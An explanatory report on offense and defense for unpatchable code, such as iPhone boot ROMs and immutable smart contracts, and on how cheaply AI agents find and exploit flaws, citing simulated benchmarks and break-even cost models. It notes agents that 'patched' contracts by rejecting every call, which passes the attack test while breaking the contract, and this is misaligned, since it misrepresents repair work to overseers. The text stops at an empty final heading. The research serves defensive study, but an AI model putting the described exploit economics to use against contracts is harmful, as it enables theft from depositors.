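# Offense and defense when deployed code cannot be patched and flaws are cheap to find

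## What makes deployed code impossible to fix?

Unpatchable code is software that nobody can change once it is in use. The start-up program in a phone's processor is unpatchable because the factory forms it as part of the chip. Many programs on blockchains, the shared public ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run, are also unpatchable. Like any software, unpatchable code contains mistakes, and some of these are vulnerabilities, or flaws, which let someone make a program do what its makers did not intend. An exploit is a working use of a vulnerability. Makers of ordinary software fix a vulnerability with a patch, a correction that users install over the faulty code. A vulnerability in unpatchable code stays open for as long as the code runs, and AI systems have made the search for vulnerabilities much cheaper.

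Four things can make deployed code impossible to fix. A manufacturer may build it permanently into a chip. A developer may put it on a blockchain with no means of changing it. Someone with the power to change it may give that power up. Or its maker may close down, leaving nobody who can write a correction.

### The ordinary patch cycle

Most repairs follow six phases, according to CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. (CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center, has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988.) First, a researcher discovers a vulnerability. The researcher then reports it to the vendor, the company behind the product, or if necessary to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The vendor validates the report and ranks it against other waiting reports. Next, the vendor develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch. The parties then announce the vulnerability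 and the remedy to the public. Finally, the deployers, the people and organizations that run the software, install the remedy.

The cycle depends mainly on the vendor and the deployer, because only the vendor prepares patches and only the deployer can install them. A reporter can confirm that a patch works, and a coordinator can offer advice and workarounds, but neither has the job of changing the code. If the vendor cannot write a correction, or the deployer cannot install one, the flaw remains. Publicizing the flaw then lets users learn that they should stop using the product, but it also lets attackers learn where to look. According to CERT/CC's *CVD Guide*, knowledge of vulnerabilities can increase adversaries' advantage when deployers have no way to reduce the risk.

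### Code in silicon and products without a maker

A boot ROM (read-only memory) holds the first code a chip runs when it receives power. In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for the boot ROM in Apple's A5 to A11 chips, used in iPhones from the 4S to the X. Apple was in business and regularly updated its phones. Only the last phase of the cycle failed, because no update can write to read-only memory. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, who wrote CERT/CC's notice on the flaw, concluded that the one sure remedy was to replace the device with one that used a different chip.

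They also described limits on the damage. An attacker must have the phone in hand and plug it into a computer, a restart undoes any changes to the software, and the owner's PIN or fingerprint still protects the most sensitive data. A different boot ROM flaw might have none of those limits and would be just as permanent. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published an exploit for another permanent flaw, in the A12 and A13 chips, according to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026).

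When a device's manufacturer has closed, the cycle breaks much earlier. A network camera, for example, may still accept updates, but a researcher who finds a flaw in it has no manufacturer to report it to, and the source code (the human-readable program text) needed to write a patch may be lost. If the camera accepts only software with the manufacturer's digital signature, it will also reject a volunteer's patch. A coordinator can still publish a warning, and the owner can unplug the camera.

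Code can also go unpatched when its maker is still in business but neglects it. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that some infrastructure relies on barely maintained parts, such as niche web services and embedded systems (small computers inside other equipment). They expect AI agents to make these targets worth attacking, where the manual effort once put attackers off. This is a forecast from a position paper, not a measurement. Losing the maker is a less absolute barrier to patching than having the code in silicon, since somebody who acquired the source code and signing keys could start issuing patches again.

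### How a smart contract works

The other two ways code becomes unpatchable involve smart contracts, which are programs that live on a blockchain and hold and move funds by their own rules. A blockchain records every transfer, as a bank's ledger does. Unlike a bank's ledger, it is public and permanent, and a network of independent computers maintains it instead of a bank, as Willett (2024) explained for a US federal appeals court in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

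Ethereum, the leading blockchain for smart contracts, has two types of account. A person controls an ordinary account with a private key, which works like a password. The other type is a smart contract. It also has an address and a balance, but *Introduction to smart contracts*, Ethereum's page for developers, notes that no user controls it and that it runs as programmed. Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s, compared such a program to a vending machine, which checks the customer's payment and releases the selected snack without a clerk.

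A developer writes the contract, and a compiler translates it into bytecode, the machine-level form that the blockchain stores. The developer sends the bytecode to the network in a transaction and pays a fee. After that, anyone can call the contract's functions by sending a transaction to its address. A simple savings contract might have one function for deposits, another for withdrawals, and a table of how much each person has deposited. The withdrawal function looks up the caller in the table and pays out no more than the caller's share. If the developer wrote that check incorrectly, the contract will pay people who are owed nothing, and no person reviews the payments.

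Code and balances are public because the whole network has to agree on them. Each computer that checks the ledger must be able to run a contract and reach the same result as the others, so each needs the program and its data. This also lets users inspect the terms before they put money in. *Introduction to smart contracts*, Ethereum's page for beginners, presents this visibility as an advantage over traditional contracts. Bytecode is hard for people to follow, so many developers also publish their source code, and websites that index the blockchain confirm that it matches the bytecode. But thieves can also study the program at leisure and see in advance how much money a successful exploit would yield.

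Theft from a contract takes effect at once because the exploit is itself a transaction. The contract runs its code and pays, the network records the payment, and no bank can hold or cancel it. The *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026), from the cryptocurrency-tracing company Global Ledger, covers 255 hacks from 2025. In the fastest case, the thief began moving the stolen funds after two seconds, and in about 76% of cases the funds had moved before anyone publicly reported the hack.

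Victims sometimes recover stolen funds. In *Crypto Hacks H1 2026*, Sypalo and Syrotin (2026) counted 224 hacks in the first half of 2026, with losses of about $1.32 billion. Victims got something back in 16 of them, recovering 10.86% of the total losses, up from 4.6% a year earlier. In three cases the thieves accepted a bounty of roughly a tenth and returned the rest. In another, the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, froze $71 million by temporarily rewriting one of the network's core contracts. It could do this only because it still had the power to change the code. The count also includes phishing and private key theft. Contract flaws accounted for 150 of the 224 hacks, and the recovery rate for those alone may be different.

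### Contracts that nobody can change

A contract's code is fixed by default. Developers can plan around this with a proxy, a fixed contract that forwards calls to a second contract, and an admin key, a secret key whose holder can replace that second contract. Liquity V2, a lending system on Ethereum, launched without this arrangement. On February 12, 2025, its team learned of a possible flaw in the system's Stability Pools, where users deposit money to earn a return, and confirmed it the next day. Liquity had no administrative role over the contracts (Liquity, *V2 Redeployment Updates*, 2025), so it could neither halt the pools nor correct them, and it urged depositors to withdraw their money.

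The team then wrote a fix, put the corrected code through a five-week audit contest with more than 800 researchers, and released it on May 19 as a separate new system. Every phase of the patch cycle before installation worked, but nobody could install the fix in the old contracts, so each depositor's money was at risk until that depositor moved it. Liquity was fortunate that whoever found the flaw reported it to the team, which knew of no user losses when it confirmed the flaw.

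A contract can start out changeable and later become permanent, as happened with Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash is a mixer, which pools deposits from many users so that outsiders cannot easily link the money going in to the money coming out. Its developers uploaded the first contracts in 2019 and at first kept the ability to update the pools. In 2020 they gave up that ability in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least twenty contracts permanent. Willett stressed that nobody can undo such a step. Holders of the project's voting token can still decide some optional features, but they have no say over the pools. A flaw that the developers could have patched in 2019 would now stay in place. The Defiant reported that Aztec Labs also no longer held any admin keys when an attacker drained its retired Aztec Connect system in June 2026, so the company could not pause or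 upgrade the contracts.

### Why designers choose immutability

Designers accept this danger because an operator who can replace faulty code can also install code that takes the deposits, as can a thief who steals the operator's key. Ethereum's page for beginners illustrates the wider problem with a bet between two cyclists, Alice and Bob, in which Alice wins and Bob refuses to pay. A contract that holds both stakes and pays the winner by rule prevents this, but only if Bob cannot change the rule after the race.

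Even a limited power over deployed code brings back some need for trust. *Smart contract security*, Ethereum's guide for developers, recommends an emergency stop that can block calls to a faulty function, and it acknowledges that users must then trust the developers not to use it for their own ends.

*Bridging Immutability with Flexibility* (Hossain, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) gives two technical reasons for immutability, reliable execution and a dependable audit trail, but notes that bugs need fixing. The same tension appears in ChainSecurity's *Liquity Bold Audit*, which rated the trustworthiness of Liquity's system as high because its design is immutable and requires little trust in any party. The audit also cautioned that the contracts were very complex, which raises the risk of error, and that no audit can uncover every vulnerability.

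Giving up control can also put code beyond the reach of some government sanctions. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. In 2024, a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning the service's immutable contracts. Such sanctions apply to property, and in the court's view nobody can own a program that nobody can control.

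A boot ROM is immutable for a different reason. The owner of an iPhone already trusts Apple, which can update nearly all of the phone's software. When the phone starts, each program checks Apple's digital signature on the next before running it, but nothing checks the first program, which is stored in the boot ROM. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes this code as "implicitly trusted", and it contains the key for checking the signature on the second program. If an attacker could rewrite it, the phone would accept any software the attacker chose. Apple therefore sets the code permanently when the chip is manufactured, which stops attackers from altering it but also means Apple can't correct its flaws.

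### The offense-defense balance

How much this permanence helps attackers is a question about the offense-defense balance, a term from the study of war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines how each state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe. It argues that this problem is less severe when defense has the advantage over offense, and that geography and technology influence which side has the advantage.

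Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, applied the idea to cyber conflict and defined the balance as the benefit of offense minus its cost, relative to the benefit of defense minus its cost. Her example was Stuxnet, the program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment plants. In a Belfer Center policy brief on the same research, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, she estimated that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. The expense was still worthwhile to both sides because the nuclear program mattered so much to them, which is why she counts benefits as well as costs. She concluded that one can speak of a balance only for particular operations between particular adversaries, not for cyberspace as a whole. Other scholars appear to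 lean toward the view that offense has the advantage, but they have reached no consensus, according to the review *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025).

For a single program, the comparison can be simplified to what an attacker must spend to succeed against what a defender must spend to prevent it. Slayton describes attackers and defenders racing to find the same vulnerabilities, attackers to exploit them and defenders to patch them. Larger and more complex systems contain more vulnerabilities, which favors the attacker. Well-run organizations reduce this advantage by checking software before release, scanning it continually afterwards and updating it. The owner of unpatchable code can still check it before release and scan it afterwards, but cannot update it when a scan finds a flaw.

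## Why would cheaper discovery help attackers more when nothing can be patched?

New tools make searching for flaws cheaper for both attackers and developers, since both can run them on the same program. People usually expect defenders to gain in the end because a program contains a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough will find and close nearly all of them. If the code cannot be patched, though, its owner can close flaws only before release.

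### More searching helps attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides of a conflict spend more. For software, they counted zero days, which are vulnerabilities that an attacker has found and the defender has not. By "the defender" they meant everyone with an interest in patching the software. To simplify, they assumed that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, and that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until nothing is left to find.

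Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. For each flaw the attacker holds, there is a D/N chance that the defender knows it too. On average, then:

zero days = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a program has ten flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each side finds one flaw, the attacker has an average of 0.9 zero days (flaws the defender hasn't found), because the two sides have probably found different flaws. The average rises to 2.5 if each side finds five flaws, falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and reaches zero if each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same rise and fall in a model of ground invasions, where an attacker can concentrate its forces at gaps in the defender's line until the defending army is large enough to close them.

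Better tools work like extra investment by both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected automated discovery, all else being equal, to help attackers up to some point and defenders beyond it. They expected defenders to have a decisive advantage if their tools found most of the flaws in their systems faster than developers introduced new ones. Automation might also lead both sides to find the same flaws more often, which favors the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore called the short-term effect ambiguous.

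### The step that needs a patch

Zero days eventually fall in the model because a flaw that both sides find no longer counts as a danger, since the defender can remove it. In unpatchable code, the attacker can still use a flaw that everyone knows about. Once the code is in use, the defender's discoveries drop out of the formula and the attacker can use all A flaws, so more searching keeps helping the attacker until it has found every flaw. In the ten-flaw program, an attacker who finds five flaws can use all five, where patching would have left 2.5, and one who finds nine can use all nine, where patching would have left 0.9.

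Defenders who can patch also raise the attacker's costs by searching. If they have found five of ten flaws, the attacker must find two to expect one zero day. If they have found nine, the attacker must find all ten. In unpatchable code, one flaw is always enough, however much the owners search after release. Searching may still help them limit the damage, since Liquity's team could at least warn depositors to withdraw.

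Before release, the developers can correct everything they find, and the original formula holds. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has a single round, in which each side commits all its resources at once. They guessed that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, though they had not studied this in depth. Unpatchable code looks like an exception, because the defender can act fully only in the first round, while the attacker can keep searching in every later one.

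### An example with invented numbers

In an invented example, a program has five flaws when its developers finish writing it. A review before release finds 90% of them, which leaves an average of 0.5 flaws per program. Better tools then appear that can find 60% of the flaws the review missed, so attackers who use them have an average of 0.3 exploitable flaws per program.

If maintainers can patch the program, and they patch a flaw before attackers exploit it four times in five, attackers exploit 0.06 flaws on average. If nobody can patch it, attackers exploit 0.3, or five times as many. But if the review finds 99% of the flaws, attackers exploit only 0.03, even without patches.

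| Program | Flaws left after review | Flaws later tools can find | Flaws attackers exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchable, 90% review | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Unpatchable, 90% review | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Unpatchable, 99% review | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Each result is the number of flaws multiplied by the share that the review misses, the share of those that later tools find, and the share of races that the maintainers lose. For unpatchable code the last share is always 100%, so the review has to catch more flaws to get the same result. With these numbers, a review that catches 98% of the flaws in an unpatchable program gives the same result as a review that catches 90% followed by patching.

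The result also depends on who uses the better tools first. If the developers had them before release, they would remove the 0.3 flaws that the tools can find, and attackers with the same tools would find nothing. If the tools later improved from finding 60% of what the original review missed to finding 80%, attackers would find 0.1 flaws. This assumes that a tool finds the same flaws whoever runs it, which is an extreme case of the overlap that Garfinkel and Dafoe thought would favor defenders. For unpatchable code, the overlap helps defenders only if reviewers find the same flaws before release that attackers would find afterwards.

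### How often do defenders win the race to patch?

The disadvantage of unpatchable code also depends on how well patching works in patchable code. If the maintainers in the example won only two races in five, attackers would exploit 0.18 flaws in the patchable program, compared with 0.3 in the unpatchable one.

Evidence on the race comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at finding flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these firms with Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and software vendors took no longer than before to fix flaws reported by outsiders. A second comparison, with large firms outside China, found no change in the number of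 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited. Attackers appear not to have been using the additional flaws yet.

The result is encouraging for code that its makers can patch, but imprecise. Only 13 firms had access in Mosk's main sample, and his estimates rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. The firms are also among the best equipped in the world to fix their software. Even so, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them not yet public, while Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 extra disclosures a month. He concluded that fixing flaws may become the limiting step, and noted that a fix protects only users who install it.

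Pesoli (2026) argues in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that the bottleneck now extends beyond finding flaws to checking and ranking a growing stream of reports, some of them worthless, and to writing and shipping fixes. Volunteer-run open-source projects suffer most, in Pesoli's view. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks. In one scenario, patching improves enough but discovery does not, and growth in attacker activity overtakes the defenders. An owner of unpatchable code has the opposite problem, because better discovery cannot make up for having no patches.

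*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) measures the period of exposure as the time defenders need to repair a flaw minus the time attackers need to develop a reliable exploit. If a repair takes 30 days and an exploit takes 20, the software is exposed for 10 days. If AI makes exploit development four times faster, the exploit takes 5 days and the exposure lasts 25. Unpatchable code can never be repaired, so its exposure has no end, and faster exploit development only makes it start sooner.

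Faghani also simulated networks of 260 connected systems and compared ways of protecting them. With discovery at eight times its normal speed, doubling repair capacity left a measure of overall risk at 0.66, while weakening the connections between systems by 60%, with no extra repair capacity, left it at 0.83. The model's settings did not come from real organizations, but the results suggest that containing damage, which is still possible when code cannot be patched, may be a weaker protection than repairing the code.

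### Frozen code gains no new flaws

Leaving code alone can also help defenders, because a patch is new code and can contain new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds flaws during the contest, which is unrealistic for most software but true of code that nobody can change. In Faghani's model, discovery eventually exhausts the supply of flaws if developers introduce no new ones. If they keep introducing flaws, the pressure never ends, however many anyone finds.

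In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They traced the origins of 140 vulnerabilities that became known over seven and a half years, beginning in 1998. Of these, 87 were already in the code at the start. The other 53 arrived with code that the developers added or changed later, so a frozen copy of the 1998 system would not have had them.

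It would also have kept the other 87. And not all of the 53 came from patching, because OpenBSD's developers were also adding features. The release with the most reported flaws for its size, 33 per million lines of new or altered code, added security software that included OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The original code had 8.6 per million lines. Maintainers who made only small repairs would probably introduce fewer flaws. But experience does not seem to solve the problem. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and the Firefox browser for nine. They found that both became more secure, but today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

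In the invented example, patching prevented 0.24 exploited flaws on average. Each new flaw that an update introduces and review misses adds 0.12, because later tools find it 60% of the time and maintainers then lose the race to patch it one time in five. Updates would therefore have to introduce two such flaws before the patchable program did as badly as the unpatchable one. That would take a lot of careless updating in a program that began with five flaws and had a good review, but it might not in a large program that changes every week.

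### Do old programs run out of flaws?

Supporters of frozen code can also argue that it gets safer with age, as people find its flaws one by one. Researchers have disagreed about whether even ordinary software gets safer this way.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that finding and fixing flaws leaves noticeably fewer to find. He used a public database to examine how quickly people found flaws in particular releases of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux. The rate did not clearly decline for any of them. He also grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for those from 1999. He could not rule out that people go on finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. He reached this result even though he assumed that patches never add new flaws, which favors finding and fixing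 them.

If the supply of flaws is that large, patching one does little to stop attackers from finding another, so the inability to patch matters less than the example suggests. It would still matter for any flaw that attackers already know about, because a patch would stop them from using it again. A smart contract is also far shorter than an operating system, so it should have fewer flaws and be easier to review thoroughly.

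Ozment and Schechter questioned the database because it did not reliably record when flaws had entered the software. They dated each flaw using OpenBSD's own records of every change, and found that reports of flaws in the original code fell from 58 in the first half of their study to 28 in the second. The decline was slow, however. Half of the reported flaws in the original code took at least 2.6 years to come to light, and the researchers estimated that about a third of the original flaws were still unreported at the end. Ozment had predicted a faster decline from less data in an earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), and he later added a note telling readers to use the newer analysis.

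Together with the longer study by Shi and colleagues, this is fairly good evidence that well-maintained programs improve with age. This evidence does not apply to frozen code, because OpenBSD improved when its developers repaired the flaws people found. In Faghani's model, discovering a flaw moves it from a hidden pool to a list of known flaws, and only a repair removes it from that list. Without repairs, every flaw that anyone finds stays on the list.

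A frozen program's age can still provide evidence about its security. If a contract has held a large sum publicly for years without being robbed, attackers have probably searched it for flaws and failed. But the absence of a theft may also mean that few people looked. Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure search effort, and other researchers have found that effort and attention matter a great deal. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied a decade of vulnerabilities and concluded that factors outside the software influence the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality does.

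People who look for flaws can also switch targets quickly. Mosk found that outside researchers who had specialized in the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the firms got the AI model, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. These researchers were looking for flaws to report, but attackers can change targets just as easily.

### An audit is a snapshot

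An audit, an expert review of code for flaws, finds only what its reviewers can detect with the tools and knowledge of the time. OpenBSD's developers audited its security extensively and repaired numerous vulnerabilities before the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but the 87 original flaws came to light after that audit. Rescorla gave a similar example from OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Its team had audited the code it inherited from an older program, but some flaws in that code surfaced later.

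Knowledge of flaws changes over time, as do the tools for finding them. Rescorla considered the possibility that when someone discovers a new kind of flaw, people quickly find many examples of it in existing programs, but he did not have enough data to test this. If it does happen, even a perfect audit for every known kind of flaw will miss some flaws, and a frozen program will keep any flaw of a kind that was unknown when it was released.

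Repeating the audit whenever tools improve helps the owner of ordinary software, who can patch whatever turns up, much more than the owner of a frozen program. An attacker can also try again with each new tool, and the attempts are getting cheaper. *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an experiment in which one AI model searched 2,849 contracts for $3,476. Zhuo and colleagues point out that at costs this low, an attacker can profit even if most attempts fail. A frozen program that was once too obscure to be worth attacking can therefore become a target.

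The pace of improvement after release therefore matters more than how good the tools are at any one time. If discovery tools came close to finding every flaw, developers who used them before release would leave attackers little to find, and freezing the code would add little risk. Programs frozen before such tools existed would be at the greatest risk. Tornado Cash's pools, for example, became permanent in 2020 and could be reviewed beforehand only with the tools available then, but anyone can now search them for flaws with the tools of 2026.

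## How cheaply can AI systems find flaws in contracts?

Researchers can measure the cost of finding flaws more directly for smart contracts than for most software. Anyone can copy a public blockchain's past state and run transactions on the copy without moving real money. An AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results) can attempt a theft there, and researchers can calculate how much it would have earned.

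### Repeating past thefts

In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic and the research training program MATS, published the experiment that Schneier quoted. For their benchmark, SCONE-bench, they collected 405 contracts that attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum and two compatible blockchains. They left out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on tricking people. For each contract, an agent received the source code, an hour to work, and a private copy of the blockchain with a large balance to spend. It succeeded if it finished with a profit of at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. Ten models had eight attempts each, and together they reproduced thefts from 207 of the 405, worth $550.1 million in simulation.

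Many of these thefts happened before the models' training data ended, so a model might have remembered a published account of the flaw. The researchers therefore reported separately on contracts that attackers robbed after that point. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of 34 such contracts, taking at most $4.6 million in total. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that total, and the other 17 averaged roughly $20,000 each.

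The total therefore depends heavily on which contracts are in the sample. Xiao and colleagues tried several measures of a contract's complexity, and none correlated with how much its exploit earned. The amount of money in the contract mattered most, though the model's skill also made some difference. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulation, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by finding more places where the same flaw applied.

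In the earlier test, the amount that AI models took in simulated attacks on contracts from recent thefts doubled about every 1.3 months over the year before publication. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, repeated the test in May with 12 thefts reported after January 1, 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic shared through Project Glasswing, exploited the contracts in all 12 cases and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. For Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, they estimated that the amount doubled every 0.7 months.

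That trend deserves less weight than the success rate. In a sample of 12, a single contract holding a lot of money can double the total once a model can exploit it. Mythos Preview also succeeded on all 12, so later models can improve on its result only by taking more money from the same contracts.

### What a search costs

Every contract in SCONE-bench had a flaw that someone had already exploited. An attacker looking for new flaws has to pay for many searches that find nothing. To estimate that cost, Xiao and colleagues started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed between April and October 2025 on Binance Smart Chain, an Ethereum-compatible blockchain. They kept those that issued a recently traded currency, had published source code, and had at least $1,000 available for trading, which left 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 searched all of them once, again in simulation,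 and each found two new flaws.

GPT-5 was the cheaper of the two models, at an average of $1.22 per contract. It found one flaw for about every 1,425 contracts, so the cost per flaw was:

$1.22 ÷ (2 / 2,849) ≈ $1,738

The search cost $3,476, and the two exploits earned $1,847 each on average, for a total profit of $218, or $109 per flaw. The larger exploit was worth about $2,500, so missing either flaw would have meant a loss.

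Xiao and colleagues expect the cost to fall because attackers could use clues that cost little to check to skip unpromising contracts, and because newer models need less computation. Over four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by about 70%, so the same money would buy 3.4 times as many exploits. They measured that saving on successful runs, but nearly all of the $3,476 was spent on runs that found nothing.

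The contracts in this search also held little money. Each run cost $1.22 and the average exploit was worth $1,847, so an attacker would break even if about one run in 1,500 succeeded. If the average exploit were worth $1 million, one success in about 820,000 runs would be enough to break even. Contracts holding that much have usually had more scrutiny and probably contain fewer flaws, but the cost of searching no longer protects them much.

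### Why thieves can afford more searches than bounty hunters

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system that lets a language model write an exploit, run it on a copy of the blockchain, and use the result to try again, up to five times. Gervais and Zhou ran six models twice each on 36 past thefts, spending about $335 in all. Of the 27 thefts that came from VERITE, an existing benchmark, A1 succeeded at least once on 17 (63%). ItyFuzz, a conventional tool that tries large numbers of automatically generated transactions, had succeeded on 10. OpenAI's o3-pro, the strongest of the six models, succeeded in 54% of its runs on the full set at an average cost of $3.59. The weakest models succeeded in 15 to 18% of their runs, at a cost of three to ten cents.

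A single 2021 theft accounted for $8.59 million of A1's $9.33 million in simulated takings. Gervais and Zhou tested whether the models had memorized it by deleting the contract's working code and leaving little more than its name and address. OpenAI's o3-pro still described the flaw exactly, so it must have learned about it in training. In most other cases they tested this way, the models failed without the code. The success rate is therefore better evidence of A1's abilities than the dollar total.

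Gervais and Zhou then calculated what happens when thieves and honest searchers both have such a system. They assumed that a search costs $3, that one contract in 1,000 has an exploitable flaw, and that either side is equally likely to reach it first. A thief who gets there first takes the full value of the exploit, V. An honest searcher collects a bug bounty, a reward for reporting the flaw, which they set at 10% of V. The average result of one search is then:

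thief: 0.001 × ½ × V − $3

bounty hunter: 0.001 × ½ × 0.1 × V − $3

A thief breaks even when a flaw would let them steal $6,000. A bounty hunter breaks even at $60,000, because the bounty is only 10% of the amount that could be stolen. A higher search cost or a lower rate of flaws raises both thresholds by the same proportion. If only one contract in 100,000 had a flaw, the thresholds would be $600,000 and $6 million. A 50% bounty would narrow the gap from tenfold to twofold.

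The gap also grows when both sides spend their earnings on more searches. A thief who takes $100,000 can pay for about 33,000 more, compared with about 3,300 for a bounty hunter who earns $10,000 for the same flaw.

The defender in this calculation is an outsider who searches for flaws to earn income. A search is worth more to a contract's developers and depositors because they stand to lose the whole sum. Gervais and Zhou calculated the first two rows of the table below, and the other two rows are calculated with their formula for people with a direct stake in the contract.

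| Who searches | Chance of being first | Share of V gained or saved | Break-even V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 50% | 100% | $6,000 |
| Bounty hunter | 50% | 10% | $60,000 |
| Developer, before release | 100% | 100% | $3,000 |
| Owner of a frozen contract who can rescue a fifth of the money | 50% | 20% | $30,000 |

Before release, developers are in a better position than anyone else, because nobody can race them and they can fix whatever they find. After release, the owner of an unpatchable contract may still find the flaw first but save only part of the money, so their position is closer to the bounty hunter's.

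Other assumptions in the calculation could change both thresholds. Gervais and Zhou assumed that a search always finds any flaw present, but their best model succeeded in about half its runs, and accounting for this would double both thresholds. They also left out the cost of hardware and of people to check results, and the risk that thieves are arrested or lose the money while laundering it.

The assumption of an even race also matters for the search of 2,849 contracts. If a rival reached each flaw first half the time, average takings per flaw would fall from $1,847 to about $920, well below the $1,738 it cost to find one. At least one rival was active, since a real attacker exploited one of the two flaws four days after the agents found it. Profits at this scale would go mainly to whoever searched first or most cheaply.

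### How much a delay costs the defender

Gervais and Zhou also estimated how quickly a defender must start searching. For 19 of the past thefts, they worked out how long the exploit had been possible before the theft. They then randomly paired each model's running times with these periods 100,000 times and counted how often the system would have finished before the theft.

If the search began as soon as the flaw appeared, it finished in time in 86 to 89% of cases. The paper's summary compares this with 6 to 21% after a week's delay, but only the second range includes the chance that the model produces a working exploit. When both include it, the defender's chance of success is 14 to 47% with no delay and 6 to 21% after a week, so the delay reduces it by a little more than half.

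Most of the drop in the defender's chance of finding the flaw first comes in the first day of delay. With o3-pro, that chance was 46.5% with no delay, 45.3% after an hour, 27.0% after a day and 21.0% after a week. These figures may overstate the chances of present-day defenders, because the thieves in the sample worked without such an AI system and thieves who have one would probably arrive sooner. The simulation also stops when the defender finds the flaw, but finding it first helps the owner of an unpatchable contract only if someone can still stop the contract or move the money.

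### Finding, exploiting and repairing

AI agents do better at some parts of this work than others. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 541 real thefts from 2020 to 2026 and tests agents on three tasks. For detection, an agent received little more than the contract's address and had to name the faulty function and the kind of flaw. For exploitation, it received those answers and had to write code that carried out the theft. The researchers scored this code by the share of the real thief's profit that it captured. For patching, the agent also saw the record of the original attack and had to write a corrected contract that blocked the theft while past ordinary transactions still worked.

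OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 37.5% on detection, 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on patching, at an average cost of $1.30 to $2.39 per contract, depending on the task. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 36.6% on exploitation, 7.1 points lower than GPT-5.5, at $0.37 per contract.

The exploitation score is higher than the detection score partly because the agents knew where to look in the exploitation test. Agents also scored on detection only if they named both the right function and the right kind of flaw. GPT-5.5 named the right function for 51% of contracts and the right kind of flaw for 56%. Many agents confused arithmetic errors with reliance on a price that an attacker could distort, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the two can be hard to tell apart.

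The patching result covers only 94 contracts, all of which used a proxy that let a developer install a corrected version. Only 153 of the 541 robbed contracts had a proxy. The other 388 (72%) could not have been patched after deployment.

Among the 94, stopping the attack was much easier than repairing the contract. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked 99% of the attacks, but only 1% of the patches also left ordinary use intact. Huang and colleagues had already found agents inserting code that rejected every call, which is closer to shutting a contract down than to repairing it.

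OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a similar set of tasks based on 117 serious flaws from 40 audits. Most came from competitions in which independent reviewers search code for flaws to win prizes, so the detection task resembles a review before release. In the exploit task, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%, up from 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Detection and patching were harder. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* covered a version with 120 flaws, in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 45.6% and GPT-5.3-Codex fixed 41.5%. According to OpenAI, agents sometimes stopped after finding one flaw instead of checking all the code.

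The audit firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the test and judged that at least four flaws labeled highly severe could not be exploited in practice. The low detection score still matters for unpatchable code because developers can correct its flaws only before release.

### Conflicting results on new thefts

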